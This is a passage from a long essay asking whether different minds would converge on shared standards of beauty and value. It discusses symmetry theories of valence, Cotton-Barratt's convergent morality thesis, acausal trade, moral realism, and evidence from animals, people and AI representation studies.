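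Gómez-Emilsson also thinks the brain's so-called pleasure centres work like tuning knobs that allow large parts of the brain to synchronise. He therefore predicts that stimulating them should produce no pleasure if something else prevents the synchrony, and that synchrony should still feel good without them. Testing this would be especially useful because someone who thinks the pleasure centres work differently would expect different results.

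In 2021, after a neuroscientist asked for evidence, Johnson said that his group had no peer-reviewed results yet. It was analysing brain scans of meditators and of people who had taken MDMA, and he hoped to have a paper under review within six months. No direct test of the theory appears to have come out by October 2026. Closer To Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* describes how Gómez-Emilsson turned in 2024 to cessations, brief moments in which a meditator's consciousness seems to stop. In *Reverse Engineering DMT Phenomenology with Non-Linear Optics*, QRI announced a retreat for 2026, but it was meant to find out whether optics could help explain psychedelic experiences.

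Others want to apply the theory to computers. The Center for Sentience's *The 2026 Program* describes the theory as precise enough to test in digital systems and promises a working paper. *Symmetry Landscapes of Valenced Experience* (Serna, 2026), a draft from the same group, proposes ways to measure the geometry of a language model's internal activity. Such measurements couldn't confirm the theory without an independent way to tell whether the model was feeling pleasure.

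The remaining evidence concerns sights and sounds. In *Associating (dis)consonance of harmonic intervals with emotional valences*, Pillay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people in the United Kingdom to rate 13 musical intervals, and the more dissonant ones suggested sadness and tragedy. This fits the theory loosely, but people often enjoy sad music. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* finds good support for three more ordinary explanations of why some notes sound good together, none of which requires a law of pleasure. The explanations are that the notes' frequencies resemble the overtones of a single sound such as a voice, that these frequencies interfere less with one another, and that listeners have grown up hearing such combinations.

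Evidence from pictures is less favourable to the theory. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) compares ordinary images with edited versions that were uglier or more beautiful. On a measure of left-right symmetry, the uglier versions averaged 0.620, the more beautiful ones 0.608 and the unedited ones 0.570. QRI can fairly answer that a picture's symmetry isn't the symmetry of the experience of seeing it. But then the symmetrical faces and buildings QRI cites for the theory are also only weak evidence, as is any liking for symmetry among animals.

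### Pleasure that nobody pursues

Even if the theory is true, it doesn't follow that every mind seeks symmetrical experiences, and Johnson doesn't claim that it does. One critic described a learning agent whose programmer could make it seek more symmetrical states, seek less symmetrical ones or ignore the difference. Johnson replied that an agent that sought suffering would be extraordinarily hard to evolve, and much harder to build than a normal one. But he granted that behaviour and valence aren't directly linked. He compared this to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, saying that evolution usually makes behaviour and valence correspond, much as it gives intelligent animals certain goals, but that they don't have to correspond.

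This concession leaves open why evolution would link them. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if pleasure has no direct effect on behaviour, selection would not directly favour attaching it to food rather than to injury. Johnson answers that symmetry is a useful principle for organising a brain, so evolved creatures would tend to move towards it anyway. That may be so, but the link would then depend on how brains work, and a mind with a different design might not have it.

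In people too, how much someone wants something can differ from how much they like it. QRI gives the examples of drug addicts, who may crave something they hardly enjoy, and advanced meditators, who may greatly enjoy states they don't crave.

Some researchers tie valence to motivation more closely. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a "painkiller test" for language models, in which a model can press three buttons without knowing at first what they do. One strengthens the internal activity that researchers suspect encodes valence, another weakens it and the third does nothing. If the activity does encode valence, the model should learn to prolong good states and end bad ones. On this approach, a state that an agent always worked to prolong would hardly count as suffering. All minds with valence would then tend to pursue pleasure, but largely because we had defined pleasure as something minds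 pursue, and they could find it in completely different things.

A possible mind also needn't be conscious. A mind without experiences has no place on Johnson's scale, but it could still rank proofs by length. And a conscious mind that understood the scale perfectly could care more about something else. For example, a mathematician might spend a miserable month looking for a ten-line proof even though she knows she would feel better if she took a break.

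## The case that reflection and cooperation lead to shared values

Even if Deutsch and Johnson are wrong and no standard exists independently of minds, many minds might still come to agree about what is good through reflection and cooperation. This argument concerns value more than beauty.

### The convergent morality thesis

In March 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed what he called the convergent morality thesis. It concerns a mind's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what the mind would want after thinking its values through as fully as possible. The thesis is that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, approximately coincide. If a large group of aliens agreed with each other but not with us, the thesis would still be false.

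This thesis is only about a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, so it allows for many exceptions, including the twin that loves patternless rows. It is also compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds could exist and not how common they are. But "non-tiny" has no definite meaning without a measure over possible minds, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't propose one.

If he is right, what is good has a short description. Cotton-Barratt points out that a short program could refer to human values indirectly, perhaps as whatever evolved social intelligences would want after moral reflection, though many people who write about advanced AI believe these values are too complex for any short program to capture. He suspects that both "evolved social intelligence" and "moral reflection" have short definitions, though working out the answer might take a massive amount of computation.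 But a mind can have a goal that is short to describe without valuing short descriptions. For example, a mind that wanted only to make as many staples as possible would prefer one proof to another only if it led to more staples.

Cotton-Barratt gives the thesis a probability of about 75%. He says the number isn't robust, and an earlier draft had 60%.

### What reflection does among people

Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from people. When we reflect on moral questions, we often reach answers and arguments that would have persuaded our earlier selves. He also expects to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a subject for a long time, more than he expects them to move towards his. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care mostly about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what is right, and less about their current moral views.

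He concludes that reflection leads minds to shared values in at least one region of mind-space. If it didn't do so for aliens, either reflection would have to stop working somewhere between us and them, which he finds fairly implausible, or part of morality would have to be impossible to derive, with humans making idiosyncratic choices about that part. He takes the second possibility seriously.

His first observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Two minds could each persuade their earlier selves of every change in their values and still diverge. For instance, the twin might reason its way from liking coin tosses to liking some subtler kind of disorder, using only arguments its younger self would have accepted.

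One reader replied that the observations show people share some moral assumptions and a method for making progress, but not enough to establish that they would reach the same values. The reader added that conformity could explain the overlap, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have had no contact with. Cotton-Barratt admits that his evidence about distant cultures comes mostly from past philosophers, whose societies overlapped a good deal with his own.

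Reflection may also preserve differences between species. McKay (2023) argues in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that moral reflection isn't independent of evolution, because it depends on a grasp of moral properties that we evolved before we began reflecting. If so, an alien that evolved a different starting point would reflect on different material. Yudkowsky's point about the barrel of balls would then apply to morality too.

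Cotton-Barratt says that all his intuitions apply more strongly to moral reasoning than to aesthetic reasoning, and that they feel less secure than similar intuitions about mathematics. So someone who accepts his argument should be less confident that reflection would lead minds to a shared standard of beauty than to shared moral values.

### Paperclips and staples

To illustrate a morality that can be only partly derived, Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that deeply values paperclips and another that deeply values staples. He thinks both would probably come to prohibit stealing, because the rule would help each produce more of what it values.

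Suppose that in each society a workshop has ten workers, each of whom can make ten boxes a day. If theft is common, three have to guard the wire, and the workshop makes only 70 boxes. If everyone obeys a rule against theft, nobody has to stand guard and the workshop makes 100. The calculation is the same whether the boxes contain paperclips or staples.

The rule against theft is still only a means to an end for both societies, and they have no final value in common. If someone gave every workshop a free lock that no thief could open, neither society would lose anything by forgetting the rule. If someone offered them a machine that turns staples into paperclips, the first society would run it day and night, and the second would try to destroy it.

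Even the shared rule against theft may be narrow, because each society has a reason to forbid theft among its own members but not necessarily theft from the other society. If the two are about equally strong, raids will provoke more raids, and a treaty might benefit both. But if the paperclip society becomes much stronger, it can take the other's wire with little loss to itself. Arguments that derive morality from mutual advantage often depend on rough equality of strength, and minds of different origins may not be even roughly equal.

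A rule can begin as a means and become a final value. Heylighen's account of the animal that spits out bitter berries could also apply to theft, since creatures that hate stealing in itself may do better in groups than creatures that work out each time whether to steal. If this happened wherever social creatures evolved, they might share a few final values, such as a dislike of cheating. They could still disagree about all the goals their cooperation originally served.

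Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that human morality resembles the morality of the two societies. He thinks much of it developed because it helped to make more humans, partly by helping societies prosper and win conflicts. But he believes that people who reflect have gone deeper than that, and will eventually give up making more humans as the purpose of morality. If so, he sees three possible outcomes:

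| Outcome | His probability | Who agrees after full reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement is temporary | 40% | Hardly anyone, because each person's values end up significantly different |
| Agreement is human | 15% | Many people, but because of human peculiarities that other minds lack |
| Agreement is wider | 45% | Many people and at least some aliens, perhaps mainly social creatures that evolved |

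He considers the human outcome least likely because it requires human minds to be much closer to each other than to other minds, whereas the other two outcomes need only one basic pattern for all minds.

But all humans have a recent common ancestor, the same kind of brain and a long history of contact, which is an ordinary reason to expect their minds to be unusually similar. Common ancestry also explains why nearly everyone has five fingers on each hand, without implying that aliens would too. Cotton-Barratt could answer that reflection removes what we merely inherited. McKay's argument gives a reason to doubt that it removes all of it, so 15% seems too low.

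His numbers are also hard to reconcile. Only the third outcome would make the thesis true by reflection alone, and he gives it a 45% chance, assuming that human morality has outgrown its original purpose. If he is nearly certain of that assumption, cooperation would have to bring about agreement in more than half of the remaining cases to raise the total to 75%.

### How far apart reflection could lead people

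In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that it is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They are writing about humanity and its descendants, so their arguments mainly support the first of Cotton-Barratt's outcomes.

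People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any goal. People can therefore agree on them as means while disagreeing about ends, like the paperclip and staple societies. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is satisfying people's preferences will both want to cure diseases. But once technology can shape lives very precisely, the first may favour a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second may see little value in it.

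People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement of this kind can become sincere, but it isn't a sign that people reached the same view by reasoning independently.

A further problem is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between them could grow as they do more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions five degrees apart. The walkers are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. People who can redesign their own minds, and who take advice from differently trained AI systems, could diverge much further.

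This comparison assumes that the ground is flat. If both walkers are in the same valley and always go downhill, they will get closer together. In effect, Cotton-Barratt thinks that many minds are reflecting in the same large valley. The human outcome would mean that people share a valley that other minds are not in. We can't tell from present agreement which picture is right, because people who have barely set off would be close together in all of them. It would be better evidence if people who started far apart and had no contact moved closer as they reflected.

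Past moral progress seems to offer some evidence of this kind. The World Values Survey shows a shift towards secular and self-expressive values as societies industrialise and then become knowledge economies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill give several explanations for the shift that don't imply it will continue. It might be a historical accident, and could have gone differently if China had industrialised first. Liberal societies might do better economically for now, which could change once human labour has no economic value. Or globalisation might reward conformity by making trade easier and war less likely. People with modern values will also, unsurprisingly, think history has been moving in the right direction.

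Some moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of that, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People who don't yet exist can't complain about not being created, either. So even if protest has reliably improved human morality, it won't settle some of the questions minds would have to agree on.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help people reflect far more and to remove many disagreements that rest on factual or logical mistakes, but they doubt that it would remove the rest. People could use superintelligent advisers the way politicians usually use human ones, choosing those who share their worldview and asking how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that ethics has many "free parameters". For example, people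 who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide exactly which sort of experience is best. If no answer is correct, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same one.

New scientific knowledge might narrow the range of answers. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) argues that most moral progress follows from scientific progress, because people have to restate their values when they better understand what the world contains. Someone who comes to believe in a multiverse, for instance, may have to rethink how to compare infinite amounts of good. Minds of different origins could learn the same science and so describe the world in similar terms. But the original mind and its twin still disagree, even though they already describe every row of digits in the same terms.

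Moorhouse and MacAskill require closer agreement than Cotton-Barratt does. They believe that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value we could achieve, so people who agreed about nearly everything could still ruin the future by each other's standards. The approximate agreement that Cotton-Barratt requires is easier to reach but harder to define. *Long Reflection Reading List* recommends a comment on the thesis by Lukas Gloor, who thinks that there will certainly be some moral convergence but that people often overstate it.

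### Bargaining without contact

Cotton-Barratt's second route to shared values is acausal trade, a bargain between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other. He says he doesn't understand it well enough to be confident but considers it a realistic possibility.

Suppose the paperclip and staple societies live too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. Each has 100 tonnes of soft wire and 100 tonnes of hard wire. A tonne of soft wire makes ten boxes of paperclips or two of staples, and a tonne of hard wire makes two boxes of paperclips or ten of staples. Each society cares how many of its favourite objects exist anywhere, including places it will never see.

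If each society makes only the product it likes, it gets 1,200 boxes. If both instead turn soft wire into paperclips and hard wire into staples, each makes 1,000 boxes of paperclips and 1,000 boxes of staples.

| Who keeps to the bargain | Paperclips in both places | Staples in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Neither society | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Both societies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the paperclip society | 1,000 | 2,200 |
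| Only the staple society | 2,200 | 1,000 |

Both societies do better if both keep the bargain, but each would do better still by breaking it while the other kept it, and neither could punish the other for cheating. The trade therefore depends on each predicting what the other will do. Suppose the paperclip society can work out how the staple society reasons, and will make staples only if it predicts that the staple society will make paperclips. If the staple society reasons in the same way, neither can gain by planning to cheat, because the other would foresee the plan and make nothing for it.

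A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, requires less detailed predictions. An agent that believes many distant agents reason as it does can treat its own cooperation as evidence that they probably cooperate too. This is controversial because the agent's choice doesn't cause anything to happen where they are. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would not cooperate.

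In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, a reader argues that evidential cooperation implies a single best compromise morality, and that anyone who departed from it would miss out on gains from trade. On this view, a person's own values should have very little influence on what they do, since they are one sample among countless others. They should mostly consider how values and resources are distributed across the universe, and what they are well placed to provide.

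Another defender of this idea tried to predict what the compromise would contain. He argued that civilisations of social organisms build most superintelligent systems, and that these organisms tend to have morals rooted in instincts such as cooperating until someone cheats. Some of the superintelligent systems would inherit those values. The others could want almost anything, so he expected their demands to cancel out and the values of social organisms to dominate the compromise.

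Different values would cancel out in a bargain only if they were opposed. If one person wants paperclips and another wants staples, a bargain could give each of them a little. But the mind that loves short descriptions and its twin want opposite things. If they had equal numbers and resources, a compromise might give no weight to whether patterns have short descriptions. So a universal bargain could include a rule against cheating but no standard of beauty.

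His opponent replied that no value system would dominate if every kind had infinite weight across the multiverse, and that agents would have no reason to form a single economy. He expected local agreements surrounded by chaos. To answer him, a defender would need a way to weight different worlds, perhaps by their simplicity, and a reason for agents to accept that weighting. Each agent would also have to predict minds it had never observed, so agents with different guesses about which minds exist could settle on different compromises.

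### Whether a bargain counts as convergence

One reader objected that acausal trade is different from convergence, because agents who all wanted the same thing would have nothing to trade. Cotton-Barratt agreed for straightforward trades between agents who understand their own values. But he suspected that agents who noticed what others valued might take it into account as they reflected, and he wasn't sure that trade and convergence could be clearly separated.

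*Moral Trade* gives an ordinary example of a bargain between people with different values. Paul gives to the poor, eats meat, and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria cares about animals but gives little to the world's poorest people. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will donate 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

Paul behaves as if he shared Victoria's view of animals, but if she stopped donating, he would have no moral reason of his own to avoid meat. The reader's objection is right about this case, because the two share a policy without sharing a final value.

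Cotton-Barratt's reply still has some merit. After ten years without meat, Paul might start to care about animals, and then he would remain a vegetarian even if Victoria ended the deal. The trade would have caused some convergence. Something similar could happen to a civilisation that kept to a cosmic bargain for a million years, but the bargain doesn't guarantee it. The civilisation could also make staples all that time and stay just as devoted to paperclips, because the bargain never requires it to like staples.

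### What moral realism adds

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, as *Debate morality is objective* defines it. It might seem that realists should expect minds to agree and anti-realists should not. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* describes philosophers who fit all four combinations:

| | People would converge | People would not converge |
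|---|---|---|
| Realist | Someone who thinks moral facts are part of nature and reflection leads people to them | Someone who thinks one set of values is true even though human values are too different to converge |
| Anti-realist | A follower of Kant who expects reflection to lead everyone to the same ideals, but sees no further truth in them | A follower of Hume who thinks human values differ too much and none are the true ones |

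Moral realism adds a possible cause of agreement. If there are moral facts, different minds could discover the same ones, just as separate civilisations can discover the same prime numbers. But to share values, they would have to both recognise the facts and care about them. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the correct ethics would probably seem quite alien to us, so people might resist learning it or have little motivation to follow it. Bostrom's superb planner couldn't recognise moral facts because it lacks the faculty needed to understand them.

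Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes a view that many have defended, that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist even among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. If this view is correct, realism does imply that such people would eventually agree. The same reasoning about beauty would count heavily against Deutsch, because the original mind and its twin seem to meet all these conditions and still disagree about the coin tosses.

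*An Alternative to Relativism* defends divergentism, the view that deep moral disagreement is possible even though moral claims are true or false and their truth isn't relative to a person or culture. Gloor instead defines one kind of moral realism as the claim that people who want to do the most good would converge under ideal conditions. He thinks the strongest form of this claim is almost certainly false. The claim also doesn't cover minds that have no interest in doing good.

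Cotton-Barratt says that realism suggests his convergent morality thesis but doesn't strictly imply it, and that even if both are true, some causal process must still lead the minds to converge. Many of the intuitions that once drew him to realism now make him sympathetic to the thesis instead.

Agreement doesn't imply realism either. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021) describes Michael Huemer's argument that the spread of liberal values across cultures is evidence of moral truth. Nathan Cofnas replies that self-interest and its long-term effects explain the spread better, and that neither process tracks the truth. Arvan thinks Cofnas's explanation has a gap. But if self-interest did produce the agreement, it wouldn't depend on any moral facts, just as the agreement about theft between the paperclip and staple societies doesn't.

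Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on Tuesdays, and he held that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. An anti-realist can easily explain why people find this convincing, since almost nobody is indifferent to agony and most of us feel for others who are in it. But this explanation doesn't apply to an alien that is indifferent to its own future agony, and the anti-realist has to accept that the alien may not be making a mistake. Parfit can insist that it is, but whether the alien would ever agree with him depends on how its mind works.

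## What animals, people and trained models show about convergence

We have no alien minds to study yet, only those of animals, people and AI models, which all share some history. Agreement between any two of them is stronger evidence of a universal standard the more independently they developed their tastes.

### Frog calls and cricket songs

Charles Darwin wrote that some animals "have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have". In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. Male túngara frogs, for example, can add a flourish to their call, and females choose the call with the flourish about 84% of the time. In an online game, 4,196 people listened to pairs and chose the sound they liked more.

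People chose the sound the animals preferred 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This difference was on the border of statistical significance. The figure rose to 56.4% for pairs in which the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5% for pairs with a preference of at least three to one. People also answered slightly faster when they agreed with the animals.

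These percentages understate the agreement because people were inconsistent. Those who heard the same pair twice made the same choice only 63% of the time. Suppose a person picks the sound she really prefers with probability $p$ each time. She then repeats her choice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.75. So even someone with exactly the animals' tastes would choose their favourite only about 75% of the time. On this rough model, 54% agreement means that people's real preferences match the animals' for about 58% of the pairs. This is still much closer to chance than to a shared standard.

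People and animals also seem to respond to different features of sounds. Across all the pairs, people tended to prefer the lower-pitched sound, while animals tended to prefer shorter and brighter ones, and no single feature predicted both sets of choices. Unlike zebra finches, people preferred the songs of zebra finch males that had grown up without a tutor to those of males that had learned to sing properly. The biologist Tamra Mendelson, who wasn't involved in the study, cautions in Rott's *humans and animals find the same sounds beautiful* (2026) that in many cases people and animals don't like the same things.

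Thirteen of the 16 species are vertebrates, so their ears share an origin with ours. Michael Ryan, one of the study's authors, says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* that the agreement probably comes from the many properties our sensory systems share with those of other animals. The insects are a better test, because their ears evolved separately from ours. People shared Pacific field crickets' preference for an older kind of song, the chirp, over a recently evolved purr. James and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between insects, frogs, birds and mammals, but with only three insect species they could easily have missed one. If the agreement really is as strong with insects, ears inherited from a common ancestor can't fully explain it.

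### How recognition could produce a taste for symmetry

In 1994 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak, and separately Rufus Johnstone, argued in *Nature* that animals could come to prefer symmetry as a by-product of learning to recognise things. Many different minds have to recognise things, so they might come to share a taste for symmetry even if symmetry itself were of no use to them.

Bullock and Cliff's *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals* describes Enquist and Arak's simulation. An artificial eye with a seven-by-seven grid of cells fed a small neural network, which had to answer "yes" to one pattern of 25 coloured squares and "no" to others. The program showed each pattern in nine positions and four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. It repeatedly made small random changes to the network and its target pattern, and kept those that improved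 recognition. The target patterns started as random colours and became brighter and markedly symmetrical.

An irregular pattern can produce 9 × 4 = 36 different images on such an eye. A pattern that looks the same after every quarter-turn produces only nine, so the network has less to learn.

Bullock and Cliff got the same result when they repeated the simulation. Because real animals see things at many angles, they then ran it with 16 orientations instead of four. The patterns came much closer to a single bold colour, and even those that started with perfect mirror symmetry kept no complex structure. Bullock and Cliff concluded that the networks preferred uniformity, and that the elaborate symmetry had come from showing the patterns only at quarter-turns. A fish would display its markings that way only if it spent much of its time swimming upside down, straight up and straight down.

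A uniform patch is symmetrical but as dull as the blank page that causes trouble for Schmidhuber's theory. So the need to recognise things from every angle doesn't explain a liking for butterfly wings. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* argues that such simple networks may not behave like real animals' recognition systems at all.

Johnstone's explanation depends on averaging rather than rotation. Accidents of growth leave some birds with a slightly longer left wing and others with a slightly longer right wing, but the average bird is symmetrical. An animal that learns what its species looks like by averaging the examples it has seen may therefore respond most strongly to a symmetrical member, even if it has never seen one.

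### Starlings, chicks and bees

*Symmetry Preference as a Cognitive By-Product in Starlings* (Swaddle, Che and Clelland, 2004) tested the averaging explanation on 28 starlings in four groups of seven. The birds looked for food in dishes with pictures underneath. A picture of two bars marked good food, and random dots marked food that tasted of quinine. For one group the left bar was always 2.5% or 7.5% taller, and for another the right bar was always taller. A third group saw both kinds equally often, so its average pair had equal bars. The fourth group had no training.

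All the birds then chose between new pictures, half with equal bars and half with one bar 5% taller. The third group fed from the symmetrical dishes more often than the other groups did, although it had never seen a symmetrical pair. The untrained birds had no preference. The averaging explanation predicts this, but the evidence is modest. Overall, the trained birds chose pictures that matched their group's average only 57% of the time, and the birds trained on one-sided pictures didn't clearly prefer lopsided bars over equal ones, although the explanation predicts that they would.

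Newborn chicks also seem to acquire a preference for symmetry. According to *Preference for symmetry is experience dependent in newborn chicks (Gallus gallus)* (2007), chicks with no experience preferred to peck at asymmetrical patterns. After normal rearing they preferred symmetrical ones, but chicks that had gone without food or been fed by hand showed no preference. The study suggests that practice in pecking at food may be important. If so, the preference depends on what an individual has done, even within one species.

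Bees can learn to prefer either symmetrical or asymmetrical patterns. Giurfa, Eichmann and Menzel (1996), in *Symmetry perception in an insect*, trained some bees to choose symmetrical patterns and others to choose asymmetrical ones, and both groups applied what they had learned to new patterns. But the bees trained on symmetry chose their kind of pattern more often, flew closer to it and hovered in front of it for longer. Bees seem to have a predisposition to learn symmetry rather than a fixed preference for it. Natural selection could have produced this predisposition because flowers are often symmetrical and it helped bees find food.

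Animals more closely related to us don't necessarily share more of our visual preferences. Mühlenbeck, Liebal and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in the Visual Perception of Symmetric Patterns in Orangutans*, tracked the eyes of 27 young Hai//om hunter-gatherers in Namibia, 25 young Germans and eight orangutans as they looked at pairs of black and white patterns. Both groups of people looked longer at the symmetrical pattern. The orangutans scanned the whole screen and showed no clear preference. Eight animals is a small sample, and looking isn't the same as liking, but the result doesn't fit the simple idea that people inherited a general love of symmetry from the ancestors of all apes.

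Some animals prefer symmetrical mates. *Non‐visual cues and indirect strategies that enable discrimination of asymmetric mates* lists swordtail fish, guppies and zebra finches among the convincing cases. Swaddle and colleagues cite other studies that found no such preference. Symmetrical mates might also be healthier, in which case the preference would be useful.

### Whether the same process would happen elsewhere

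The averaging explanation could apply to minds on other planets if the things they need to recognise are roughly symmetrical. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* gives a reason to expect that symmetry. Random mutations act on instructions for growing a body, and a symmetrical body needs shorter instructions because the same ones can build several parts. Symmetrical forms are a tiny share of all possible forms, but mutations are more likely to produce them than they would be if every form were equally likely, much as random typing into a computer is more likely to produce outputs that have short programs.

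Symmetrical things also take less effort to process. *Unsupervised Neural Network Quantifies the Cost of Visual Information Processing* describes models in which a preference for symmetry is a by-product of pressure on brains to process as little information as possible. Brains could face that pressure wherever they evolved.

If both arguments are right, many evolved minds would encounter symmetrical things and have reasons to attend to them. This is the strongest support in the animal evidence for a widely shared taste. But the starlings that saw only left-biased bars didn't develop a preference for symmetry, and naive chicks preferred asymmetry. A species whose food was always lopsided might learn to dislike symmetry. None of this applies to a mind that didn't evolve, such as the twin that loves patternless rows.

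### Curves and colours

People usually prefer curved shapes to angular ones. Munar, Gómez-Puerto and colleagues (2015), in *Common Visual Preference for Curved Contours in Humans and Great Apes*, gave people and other great apes similar choices and concluded that they share the preference. A common explanation is that sharp objects can hurt. That would give any soft-bodied creature a reason to be wary of points, but not a creature with a thick shell or a mind with no body. Researchers disagree about how far the human preference is biological; Gómez-Puerto, Munar and Nadal (2016), in *Preference for Curvature*, report that recent studies support a biological basis, though others see the preference as cultural.

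Tastes in colour are even easier to explain by diet. Keim reports in *What if animals find beauty in the world, just like we do?* that chimpanzees seem to share our fondness for red, and notes that an animal drawn to red would find ripe berries more easily. On a planet where ripe fruit was grey, fruit-eating animals would presumably evolve a fondness for grey.

The capacity to enjoy such things may be much older and more widespread than any particular taste. The psychologist Marcos Nadal, quoted by Keim, says early vertebrates already had the brain's reward system 500 million years ago. This system lets an animal enjoy a colour for its own sake. But vertebrates inherited it from common ancestors, and each species can take pleasure in different things. The biologist Richard Prum thinks animals can take aesthetic pleasure only in what they have coevolved with, as wood thrushes have with their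 songs. If he is right, two species with the same reward system would enjoy the same object only if their histories overlapped.

### Proofs and paintings

People have far more in common with each other than with crickets, so a shared standard should be easiest to find among them. The psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger looked for one in people's judgments of mathematics. Scientific American's *Comparing Beauty in Math and Art* describes their three experiments from 2019, each with about 200 online participants, most of whom had been to college but had studied no mathematics beyond university calculus.

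In the first experiment, participants read four simple mathematical arguments and rated how similar each was to each of four landscape paintings. They generally agreed about which argument went with which painting, and their answers roughly matched those of eight mathematicians. The second experiment used classical piano music and gave a similar result. In the third, people rated the arguments and the paintings on ten adjectives. For both mathematics and art, elegance best predicted whether they called something beautiful, followed by profundity and clarity. These qualities also predicted how people in the first experiment had matched arguments with paintings, so the matches probably didn't depend only on superficial resemblances such as shapes in the diagrams.

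The first two experiments show that people agree about what an argument is like, not about whether it is good. Two people can agree that a proof resembles a stormy landscape even if only one of them likes storms. The third experiment bears more directly on beauty, but it covers only four arguments. Matthew Inglis, who wasn't involved, found the results persuasive but surprising, because mathematicians in his own research had disagreed about the quality of proofs. "Elegant" is also so close in meaning to "beautiful" that the link between them may reflect how people use the words more than what they value.

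### Symmetry among people

People in quite different places can have similar tastes in abstract patterns. *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes* describes research in which people liked a pattern more when its symmetry was easier to see, with similar results in Britain and Egypt.

Tastes in actual art vary more. In Nautilus, the composer Anthony Brandt and the neuroscientist David Eagleman point out that Rococo art was rarely symmetrical and that people prize Zen gardens for their lack of symmetry. Training may matter too. *Swipes and Saves* mentions a study in which art experts didn't prefer symmetry. Perhaps experts have seen so many symmetrical designs that they want something less predictable, which would fit Schmidhuber's account of interestingness. Or people who don't care for symmetry may be more likely to become experts.

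Both groups in Mühlenbeck and colleagues' study looked longer at symmetrical patterns, but they differed when the researchers asked them to point to the pattern they liked. The Germans' choices matched their gaze in 60% of cases, while the Hai//om group's choices didn't match their gaze. So people can look longer at a pattern without finding it beautiful.

A 1973 experiment also found that people whose brains respond similarly to patterns can prefer different ones. Brandt and Eagleman describe how the psychologist Gerda Smets recorded people's brain activity while they looked at patterns, and found the largest response to those with about 20% complexity. Newborn babies also stare longest at such patterns. But when Smets asked her participants which patterns they preferred, their preferences spanned the whole range of complexity.

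Some apparent evidence for inborn tastes has turned out to come from flaws in the experiment. Babies in one study listened longer to a Mozart minuet than to a dissonant version of it, which seemed to show that people are born liking consonance. Sandra Trehub and Judy Plantinga repeated the test and found that babies listened longer to whichever version came first. Adult tastes also differ between cultures. Dissonance is common in Bulgarian folk singing, and traditional Javanese musicians like their instruments slightly out of tune with each other.

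Brandt and Eagleman conclude that no aesthetic preference is characteristic of our species. That may be too strong, since people, like Giurfa's bees, might start with a tendency towards symmetry that experience can strengthen or reverse. But if people share so little despite having the same kind of brain, a detailed standard shared by all possible minds seems unlikely.

### Models that group the same pictures together

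AI models don't have ancestors, so they might seem to be independent minds in a way that animals and people are not. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They argued that this happens because all the models are approaching a description of the same reality.

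Researchers can measure how similar two models' representations are by checking whether the models place the same pictures near each other. Each model turns a picture into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. For each picture, researchers find the ten nearest neighbours on each map and count how many pictures are on both lists. If three are, the overlap is 30%. With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated maps would have an average overlap of about 1%. The measure compares only neighbours, so two models can agree perfectly even if their numbers look completely different.

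*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) describes a later result that supports the hypothesis. Rishi Jha and colleagues translated, imperfectly, from one model's internal code into another's without any examples of the same item in both codes. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of a city by their street layouts, which can work only if the layouts are similar.

Rusnak then applied the idea to beauty. Using photographs that people had rated for beauty, he compared DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, with several CLIP models, which were trained on images and their captions. The models' maps were more alike for beautiful photographs than for unattractive or middling ones. He argues that beauty therefore has a basis in reality and isn't just a social convention.

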